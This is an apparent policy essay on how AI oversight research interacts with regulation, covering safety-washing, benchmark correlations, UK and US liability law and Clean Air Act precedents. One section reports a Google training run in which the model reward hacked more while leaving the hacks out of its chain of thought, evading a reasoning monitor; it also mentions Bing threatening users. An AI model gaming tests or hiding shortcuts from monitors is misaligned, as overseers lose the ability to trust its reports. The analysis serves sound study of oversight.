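Officials who do notice a demonstration may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule under which outside testers would check how companies supervise their AI agents. A company shows the ministry a monitor that caught 95 per cent of harmful actions in its own experiment and offers to use it voluntarily, so the ministry drops the rule. Even if the monitor is good and the company reported its results honestly, the company can later raise the monitor's threshold or switch it off without breaking any law, and no outsider will check whether the 95 per cent figure holds for next year's model.

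An oversight paper can weaken rules only if someone in government has heard of it, and the results that officials hear about are unlikely to be a fair sample. A company has policy staff who can take a favourable result to a ministry within days, and it has little reason to publicise a method that failed. Most academic researchers have no staff to take their results to officials.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

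The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". The standard example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, and so reduces its laundry bill. Some people in AI ethics were using "safety-washing" by about 2018, and the word later spread among researchers worried about catastrophic risks. The online essay *Beware safety-washing* lists ways a company might do it, such as choosing whichever idea of safety suits its business, or setting up a safety team that appears in publicity but has little power. Two of the harms it describes bear directly on regulation: people come to believe that the problem is under control, and the company has less reason to do costly safety work because it already has a reputation for safety.

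A monitor that a company installs for publicity may catch some harmful actions, just as reusing hotel towels saves some water. It harms regulation when officials see it and stop asking for more.

### Safety technology as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use protective technology to weaken regulation even when the technology works. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers can write code to reduce the law's burden on them. Wu distinguished two strategies, avoidance and change. In avoidance, a company arranges its activity so that an existing law doesn't apply or is hard to enforce, as file-sharing services tried to do with copyright. In change, it tries to get more favourable law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that companies can also use technology to change the law. They examine six technologies,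 three as means of avoidance and three as means of change.

| Technology | How companies present it | How it can weaken regulation, according to Yew and Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Privacy and security | Companies can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, so privacy law does not cover it |
| Decentralised training | Privacy and shared benefits | Data stays on users' devices, so companies can argue that they never collect it |
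| Synthetic data | Less bias, more privacy | Companies can sidestep requirements for consent and attribution |
| Open-source models | Innovation and shared research | Companies can ask for exemptions from new rules |
| Evaluations | Scientific rigour | Voluntary commitments look sufficient, and companies become the technical authorities |
| Alignment techniques | Safety without constant human input | Officials overlook the people involved, and it becomes unclear who is liable |

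The argument about evaluations begins with a company's promise to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. The promise depends on the tests, so the company describes them as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies call the same science too immature to legislate on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about California's SB 1047 in 2024 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies, universities and government institutes then do more research, which makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary promises look more adequate. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn the land ahead of a fire to remove its fuel.

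Their argument about alignment applies more directly to oversight methods. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model checks answers against written principles, with little human involvement. According to a European Parliament document, the method "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. Officials who believe this may see less need for people to supervise the system, and if it causes harm, the company can blame an automated process. Debate and monitoring also use AI to check AI, so a successful demonstration of either could have the same effect.

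Most of Yew and Judge's evidence comes from companies' blog posts, policy documents and submissions to governments. These are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that any technology changed a law. The strongest example is open-source software, which Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave out of its AI Act. The final Act contains a partial exemption, but ordinary lobbying alone could explain it. The SB 1047 example is less clear than it looks, because Anthropic had concluded by August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

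### When using a method is optional

The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that better oversight methods might even make things worse if nobody has to use them ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). It assumes that developers with more capable models improve them faster, that high safety standards slow a developer down, that reckless developers are more dangerous than careful ones, and that without strong advocacy for regulation, careful developers will adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones. On these assumptions, each new method slows the careful developers, while the reckless ones keep their pace and attract more investment. Eventually the leading company is more reckless than it would have been if researchers had never published the methods.

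The post gives no data on how much safety work slows developers, and its author thinks this is perhaps the weakest assumption. The delay depends heavily on how much computation the safety work uses. If progress were proportional to computation, a developer that gave up 5 per cent of its computation for monitoring would fall about two and a half weeks behind over a year, and one that gave up half would fall six months behind. The shorter delay is probably too small to decide who leads, unless early leads grow quickly. The author also concedes that customers may prefer safer companies and that reckless ones may suffer accidents that set them back.

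If the argument is right, it supports cheap methods and binding rules more than it supports stopping the research. A rule that applies to every developer removes most of the advantage of being reckless. The post's best scenario combines strong research with strong policy, and the post recommends spending more on advocacy, ideally without cutting research budgets.

### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

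Regulators will often see safety work reported as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measure anything separate from how capable a model is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of results on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, as each model's capability score.

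They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The table gives some of the results.

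| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated prompts designed to get past its safeguards | −28.4% |
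| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, including GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers use in scalable oversight experiments. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model and then present the result as progress in oversight, even though the larger model might also produce more flattery and more accurate information about biological weapons.

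Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable, but the correlations don't establish that. They describe how well models answer the questions on their own, whereas an oversight experiment can keep the models the same and measure how much a method helps the judge. If a judge gets 60 per cent of the questions right alone and 75 per cent after watching a debate, the improvement can't come from a larger model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers and companies tend to ignore such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and its correlation with capability was 76.8 per cent. A regulator can guard against this by asking how much the method improves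 the score when the models stay the same, instead of asking for the final score.

The models in this experiment are now old, and some of the correlations may have changed. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

### What companies choose to study

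Officials could also get a misleading picture because companies publish more about some safety problems than others. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large developers and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies' work was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, two of the safeguards that operate after release.

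Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. People are also more likely to come across the companies' papers. When credit for joint papers is divided, the companies had fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities but about 50 per cent more citations.

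This lack of papers means that an official who relies on published research will learn much more about how models behave in laboratories than about how well safeguards work in use. The companies hold most of the data that could correct this, and they may filter and monitor their products without publishing anything about it. The gap also doesn't show that they neglect safety in general, since safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of their papers, compared with 12 per cent at the universities.

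### A training run in which the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts

A safety measure can improve while the behaviour it is supposed to track gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented Google's safety work on its new model in October 2026, describes a case involving reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought as well. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its written reasoning.

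*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

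Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26 per cent. At the start it would have mentioned 89 shortcuts and left out 11. By the end it would have mentioned 80 and left out 46. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would find slightly fewer shortcuts than before, even though the total had risen and the number it missed had quadrupled. An official who saw only the 61 per cent fall in hacking-related words would be even more misled.

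The run was small and was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The rise in hacking could have happened anyway as training went on.

A monitor's test results can also go out of date without anybody noticing. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. A regulator who had accepted chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard at the time would have relied on an untested assumption.

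Google's result also counts against the view that oversight research mainly reassures people. The company published the figures itself and used them to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It detected the silent hacks by checking solutions as well as reasoning, and a regulator could require the same comparison from any company that relies on reading its models' reasoning. Published research that exposes such a failure gives officials a reason to be stricter.

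### Asking for more evidence as a way to delay

Opponents of regulation can also use failures, by arguing that the science isn't ready and legislators should wait. Casper and colleagues show how old this argument is by quoting from past debates over several industries. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". A 2024 letter from members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

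Green's "always" goes too far, since some proposed rules do lack support. Similar wording also doesn't prove a similar motive. The comparison with tobacco is more convincing when the people who ask for evidence also control it. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023.

AI companies have also argued that the remedies are immature, as Amodei did about evaluations. Oversight research could therefore help to delay rules whether its methods work or fail. If a method works, a company can say that it has the problem under control, and if the method fails, the company can say that it is too early to legislate. This also makes the case against the research hard to test, because critics can count either result as support for their view.

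Casper and colleagues respond by separating rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as duties to document, report and allow inspection. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but they think it is a reason to adopt the second, because those rules produce the missing evidence. One of their 15 proposals would require developers to commission risk assessments from independent third parties. They compared six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none fully required this, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly did. Illinois has since passed its audit requirement.

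Independent checks would solve much of the problem in the ministry and monitor example. The ministry could accept the monitor on condition that an outside red team attacked it each year, using the company's current model, and reported how many harmful actions got through. The company would then have to keep defending its claim of 95 per cent.

### Telling reassurance from progress

A method that works can either strengthen or weaken regulation. In California, the carmakers' crankcase control and the independent companies' exhaust devices were both real technology, but the carmakers volunteered theirs, while the exhaust devices triggered a legal duty. The useful test is whether a binding duty follows the demonstration or a company offers the demonstration in place of one.

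By this test, the record in AI is mixed. California made developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory, so the voluntary work did not prevent a law. But the law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains, much as the EU's Code gives providers a say in what counts as best practice. Newsom had also vetoed the stronger SB 1047 the year before. If companies had had no frameworks to point to, California might have passed a stricter law or none at all, and the test can't show which. Comparing a bill's early drafts with the final text helps somewhat, particularly if a requirement disappeared after a company described what it was already doing.

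The White House accord will be a clearer case, because its promises, such as hiring outside auditors, are specific and Congress has an alternative, the duty of care in the draft Senate bill. If Congress makes the audits compulsory, the companies will have helped show that such a rule is workable. But the voluntary audits will have replaced the duty of care if senators cite the accord as their reason for dropping it.

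## Duties of reasonable practicability and reasonable care

British safety law and American negligence law both contain general duties to take precautions. Such a duty can become stricter without any change in its wording, because a cheaper method can make an optional precaution compulsory. The low citation rates that sceptics point to would then matter much less.

### The British test and the mine roof

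The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and to avoid exposing the public to risks from their businesses, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces much of the Act, says it sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. Carnegie UK (2024) recommended the Act to a parliamentary committee as a model for AI and called its duty "effective and futureproofed". Deaths at work have fallen from about 650 employees in 1974 to fewer than 150 workers a year recently, though Britain has also lost most of its mines and heavy industry.

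The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes mainly from an older case. A section of underground roadway collapsed on a miner named Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued. The law at the time required mine owners to make such roads secure. The charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner could escape civil liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

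In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said, in a passage lawyers still quote, that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The Coal Board had not made that comparison for the roadway that fell.

Owners do sometimes win, as in 1954, when the House of Lords excused the operator of a gypsum mine where a roof fall had killed a miner. Nobody had a way to detect the kind of rare geological fault that caused the fall, and props throughout the mine would have been costly and might not have held. A reliable, inexpensive detector could have changed the result under the same statute.

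The word "gross" makes the British test demanding, because a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE has never fixed how much more, but at a public inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s it suggested factors between about 2 and 10, with the highest for serious risks to the public. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers, points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim and came before the 1974 Act. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about noise in textile factories, Lord Mance thought that requiring gross disproportion added to the words of the statute.

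In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the prosecutor must show that the employer exposed people to a risk, but not that anyone was hurt. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In the 1990s the courts upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees for exposing passers-by to the risk of legionnaires' disease from badly maintained cooling towers, without proof that anyone had caught it.

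This arrangement would suit AI, where the developer has most of the information. If a British developer with such a duty claimed that monitoring its agents was too expensive, it would have to prove the claim.

### When a new method becomes good practice

Employers and inspectors seldom weigh risks and costs from scratch. A contributor to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for safety professionals, writes that companies usually follow industry practice, taking account of regulators' guidance. That is only one practitioner's view, but HSE does expect companies to follow established good practice as a minimum, and in most cases accepts this as enough. Good practice here means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a given situation, which may come from its own guidance, standards bodies or an industry association.

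HSE accepts that good practice changes as technology improves or gets cheaper. But its guidance tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter standard just because a few organisations have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate the standard and recognise it as good practice. A debate experiment in a published paper would fall well short of this, as would a monitor that one developer used on its own agents. What the duty requires can change while its wording stays the same, but usually only after someone has brought the demonstration to officials and they have made a decision.

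Where no good practice exists, HSE expects a company to compare risks and costs from first principles. This is probably the situation for most oversight of advanced AI today. A laboratory result is most likely to count in such a comparison, as evidence that a further precaution is possible and of roughly what it costs.

British civil courts also expect employers to keep up with new knowledge. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a case about a factory worker who died of cancer after exposure to oil, the judge held that an employer can generally follow recognised practice, but must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops and must not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than most about a risk may have to take more precautions than others. In the 2011 noise case, two large textile companies became liable from an earlier date than smaller employers because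 they had understood the danger sooner. A developer whose own staff publish research on monitoring would find it hard to claim that it did not know about the method.

### Learned Hand's formula and the tugs without radios

In American negligence law, people and companies owe reasonable care to anyone their activities might foreseeably harm. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, this general duty already covers frontier AI developers if their negligence causes physical injury or property damage.

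The best-known attempt to define reasonable care concerns a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and sank with a cargo of flour. The man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

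B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is better read as how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The formula has no equivalent of gross disproportion. Under it, the claimant must also prove negligence, whereas under the 1974 Act the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. American judges usually explain reasonable care to juries in general terms, without numbers, but courts mainly consider the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of avoiding it.

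Hand had already considered untaken precautions in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case in the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges towards New York when an easterly gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The opinion records the trial judge's finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers. With receivers, their crews could have heard that the weather was changing and taken shelter in time. Four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs, a website of case summaries for law students.

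Most of the industry, like the tugs' owner, did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts decide what reasonable care requires.

The case is the best legal support for the hopeful view, but it involved a device already in use. Radios were cheap, the government broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the four other tugs showed what would have happened with a working set. The trial judge found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, while Hand thought only one company supplied them. A court could accept everything Hand wrote and still hesitate to require a method that had worked only in an experiment.

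Courts have seldom gone as far as *The T.J. Hooper* in condemning a whole profession's practice. Washington state's Supreme Court did so in 1974, in the case of Barbara Helling, who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held that the test was so cheap and harmless that omitting it was negligent. The following year the state's legislature passed a law meant to restore the profession's own standard. If a court required an oversight method that few AI companies used, an industry that lobbied well might obtain a similar law.

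### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a developer spends £1 billion a year on computation, and its agents could cause an accident costing £20 billion. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the accident would be equivalent to about 10,000 deaths. A new oversight method would reduce the yearly chance of the accident from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

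The reduction is worth £20 billion × 1/1,000, or £20 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 5, the developer must spend up to £100 million a year to get it. If the method has a 20 per cent compute overhead, it costs £200 million, so the developer need not use it. If researchers then show that a version with a 5 per cent overhead works equally well, the cost falls to £50 million and the developer must use it.

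Under Hand's formula the limit would be £20 million, so neither version would be required. Leaving out the method would become negligent only if the researchers reduced the overhead below 2 per cent. The same paper could therefore create a duty in Britain but have no legal effect in the United States.

The result depends heavily on the probability, so the next table repeats the calculation for three reductions in the yearly chance of the accident. It gives the limits as shares of the developer's £1 billion compute bill.

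| Reduction in yearly chance | Value of the reduction | Highest overhead owed, British test with a factor of 5 | Highest overhead owed, Hand's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £200 million | 100% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | 10% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 million | 1% | 0.2% |

The British test requires the cheaper version if it reduces the chance by at least 1 in 2,000, and the expensive version if it reduces it by at least 1 in 500. The lower cost changes what the law requires only if the true reduction is between these two figures. Below that range, the law requires neither version. Above it, the law already required the expensive version, so the research saves the developer £150 million a year without making anyone safer, unless the developer had been breaking the law by not using that version.

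The benefit of a new method also depends on the precautions already in place. If the developer already has a simpler monitor that provides nine tenths of the same reduction, the new method adds only £2 million of benefit a year, and the developer no longer has a duty to adopt it at a cost of £50 million. A court may therefore overvalue an oversight method that has been tested only against having no oversight.

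### Using the tests for AI

Nobody knows the probabilities well enough to do this calculation for an AI catastrophe. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but that it was still "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the passage out in a session transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). If the institute is that uncertain, a court is unlikely to find an expert who can tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 2,000.

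An oversight experiment supplies only part of the missing figure. It may show that a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions, but not how often a real system would attempt one. The monitor might remove nearly all of the yearly risk of disaster, whether that risk would otherwise be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The reduction would be a thousand times larger in the first case, but the experiment would give the same result in both.

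The burden of proof therefore matters more for AI than it did for mines. If the developer has to prove that a precaution costs far too much relative to the risk it removes, uncertainty about the risk counts against the developer, whereas in an American negligence case it counts against the claimant.

Negligence claimants also have trouble finding out what the developer did. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" because developers make their design, training and safety choices in private. This is an overstatement, since American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. The institute has drafted a model strict liability bill, which would make developers pay for harm without proof of negligence. A published demonstration also helps, because claimants can use it instead of the company's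 records to show what was feasible, though they still need those records to show what the company did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes comprehensive documentation by developers, and draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness can reduce a responsible company's legal exposure.

Even a claimant who proves that a monitor was cheap must usually show that it would probably have prevented the harm. In the 1932 tug case, the claimants could easily show this by pointing to the four tugs that had radios. A monitor that catches 40 per cent of harmful actions might be well worth its cost, but a claimant could not use that figure alone to show that it would probably have caught the action that caused the damage.

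Negligence suits usually come after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is a catastrophe. A developer that could pay at most £5 billion in damages has little financial reason to prevent the last £15 billion of a £20 billion loss. Inspectors under the 1974 Act can step in earlier, ordering a company to improve its precautions or stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. But HSE describes its work on AI mainly in terms of workplaces and workplace equipment, and it is not clear how far the Act covers software. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records a House of Lords question about whether the Act's duties on people who design and supply articles for work apply to AI software that controls machines, designs products or supports human decisions.

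Many of the judges would also be new to the technology. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical expertise could push AI development in unintended directions. An established technical standard would reduce this danger, and the Lawfare article notes that regulatory rules and industry standards can strongly influence courts' liability decisions.

Another difficulty is that the company using a model may owe the duty while only the company that built it can install the best safeguards. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes an example from a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. In the example, a hospital trust cannot escape liability for a faulty AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developers, though it may be able to recover some of the money from them. Hospitals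 would then have a reason to ask developers about oversight before buying, but they have less influence when the developer is much larger and writes the contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass on liability by contract, and concluded that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

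### SB 1047 and the British proposal

California came close to giving frontier developers a specific duty of this kind in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to an article on Lawfare, the bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that models were safe, but legislators replaced this with the more familiar standard of reasonable care in August.

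The bill also listed factors for a court to consider in judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with comparably powerful models. A claimant could still have relied on a method that no company used, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, but the comparison with competitors would have given methods already in use an advantage.

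Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objections were mostly about which models the bill covered, so the veto is weak evidence on whether reasonable care is a workable standard for AI. Developers in California still owe the ordinary duty of care. The bill would have added an AI-specific version that the state's attorney general could have enforced, in some cases before any harm occurred.

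In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that five approaches may be necessary together: a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee argued for legislation partly because voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that officials will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when the government and the developer disagree about its safety.

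The summary of the committee's report describes the duty only as one to prevent harm. Read literally, this would make a developer liable however careful it had been, and a cheaper oversight method would make compliance cheaper without changing what the law required. If Parliament added "so far as is reasonably practicable", the method could change what the law required, and a developer that hadn't used it might have to prove that doing so would have been out of proportion to the risk. Under a duty of reasonable care, the other side would probably have to prove that the developer should have used it.

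The committee also lists the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in British policy. It wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Courts and regulators could then check whether a developer's safeguards met a threshold, even if nobody could estimate the probabilities precisely. Enforcement would be harder because most companies building the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

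The four principles Burnham announced on 30 November were human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. They did not include a duty to prevent harm. The verification principle would let independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, check whether developers were managing risks effectively. Those experts could test an oversight method on a company's current models and measure its cost there, which would give a British court or regulator much better evidence than a laboratory result.

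## The "adequately demonstrated" test in US air pollution law

Under section 111 of the US Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote in 1970, a regulator decides in advance, for a whole industry, whether a technology works well enough and cheaply enough to justify a legal limit. A court in a negligence case instead looks back at what one company did before an accident. Section 111 is probably the closest American law comes to the mechanism some oversight researchers hope for.

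### How the agency sets a limit

The regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), first lists a category of plant, such as cement works or power stations, whose pollution may endanger public health or welfare. It then identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that "has been adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy needs and other effects on health and the environment. Finally, it sets the limit at the amount a plant using that system would still emit. If an uncontrolled kiln emits 100 tonnes of dust a year and the best demonstrated filter removes 90 per cent, the limit is 10 tonnes.

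The owner doesn't have to buy the filter, because plants may use any method, including a cheaper one, that achieves the same reduction (Adler and Stawasz, 2024, *Defining “Adequately Demonstrated”*). The demonstrated system therefore determines how strict the law is but isn't itself compulsory, as with the independent exhaust devices in California.

Section 111 lets EPA require more than an industry already does. For hazardous air pollutants, the Act instead bases the minimum standard on current performance. EPA's limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as what the best-performing 12 per cent achieve, or the best five plants if the category has fewer than thirty. That approach would achieve little in frontier AI, where the best five developers would be most of the industry.

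How much the test requires depends on what "demonstrated" means. The Senate committee that considered the 1970 law wrote that technology need not be "in actual, routine use somewhere", while the House committee ruled out anything "purely theoretical or experimental". Most published oversight methods are either beyond the experimental stage but not in routine use, or still purely theoretical or experimental.

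### What courts have accepted as a demonstration

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges to national rules under the Act, so its decisions largely define the test. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), manufacturers challenged a dust limit for new cement plants. The court did not require that any existing plant already be able to meet the limit. EPA could consider "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future", but it could not rely on a "crystal ball".

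The manufacturers still persuaded the court to send the rule back to EPA. EPA had based the limit partly on tests whose results and methods it did not disclose in time for anyone to check, and it had not properly answered the criticisms that followed. The court upheld the rule in 1975, after EPA had explained itself. A regulator that based an AI rule on a developer's private figures could have its rule sent back for the same reason. Publication therefore gives an outside demonstration a legal advantage, provided the paper is detailed enough for companies to challenge.

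*Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned emission limits for sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers. The court described an adequately demonstrated system as reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not "exorbitantly costly" in economic or environmental terms. It did not require that plants already meet the limit routinely. EPA's evidence for the boilers included prototype tests, results from full-size equipment, published literature and manufacturers' guarantees. A guarantee is weak evidence on its own because the manufacturer has something to sell, but it is stronger if the manufacturer must pay when the equipment falls short.

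*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned EPA's requirement that new coal-fired power stations remove up to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide. Few plants, if any, consistently achieved this. EPA had reasoned partly from a small test unit and partly from improvements that operators could make to existing equipment. The court allowed this reasoning, as long as substantial evidence showed that the improvements were feasible and would produce the required performance. It also let EPA set a lower requirement for some coal, partly to leave room for dry scrubbing, a promising method that companies had tried mainly in pilot plants.

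In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court went further and let EPA make up for missing data by reasonably extrapolating from one kind of boiler to another. EPA had evidence from power stations on using a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides, but little from industrial boilers.

The same court limited extrapolation in 1980, in *National Lime Association v. EPA*. It sent back a dust standard for lime kilns because EPA had not shown that the few plants it tested were representative of the industry. Kilns differed in their fuel and in the stone they burned, and EPA had not explained why those differences did not matter. Oversight experiments face the same problem of external validity. It would be hard to show from a single experiment, on one model with one set of tasks, that the results apply more widely.

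The courts have treated cost more leniently. They ask whether it would be "exorbitant" or more than the industry could "bear and survive", and have not required EPA to show that benefits exceed costs. In the cement case, EPA estimated that pollution controls would account for about 12 per cent of the investment in a new plant and 5 to 7 per cent of its operating costs. On that precedent, a monitor with a 5 per cent compute overhead would seem to pass this test, but a debate with a 500 per cent overhead on every query probably would not.

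### Carbon capture, from a small requirement to a large one

The most contested use of section 111 concerns carbon capture and storage. The usual equipment passes a power station's exhaust through a solvent that absorbs carbon dioxide, then heats the solvent to release the carbon dioxide, which a pipeline carries to underground storage. The heating uses energy that the plant could otherwise sell.

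EPA first relied on carbon capture in 2015, when it limited new coal-fired plants to 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A modern plant could meet the limit by capturing roughly 16 to 23 per cent of its emissions. EPA's main example of the technology was Boundary Dam, a coal-fired power station in Saskatchewan whose capture unit had opened the year before. The rule had little practical effect because hardly anyone in the United States was planning a new coal plant.

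In 2015, EPA based its limits for existing plants partly on moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that section 111 did not allow this. EPA then had to find reductions that a plant could make while continuing to run, and carbon capture offered by far the largest.

The 2024 rule therefore set limits based on 90 per cent capture. These limits applied from 2032 to existing coal plants that intended to operate beyond 2038, and to new gas plants that would run most of the time. Coal plants due to close sooner could instead burn a mixture of coal and gas.

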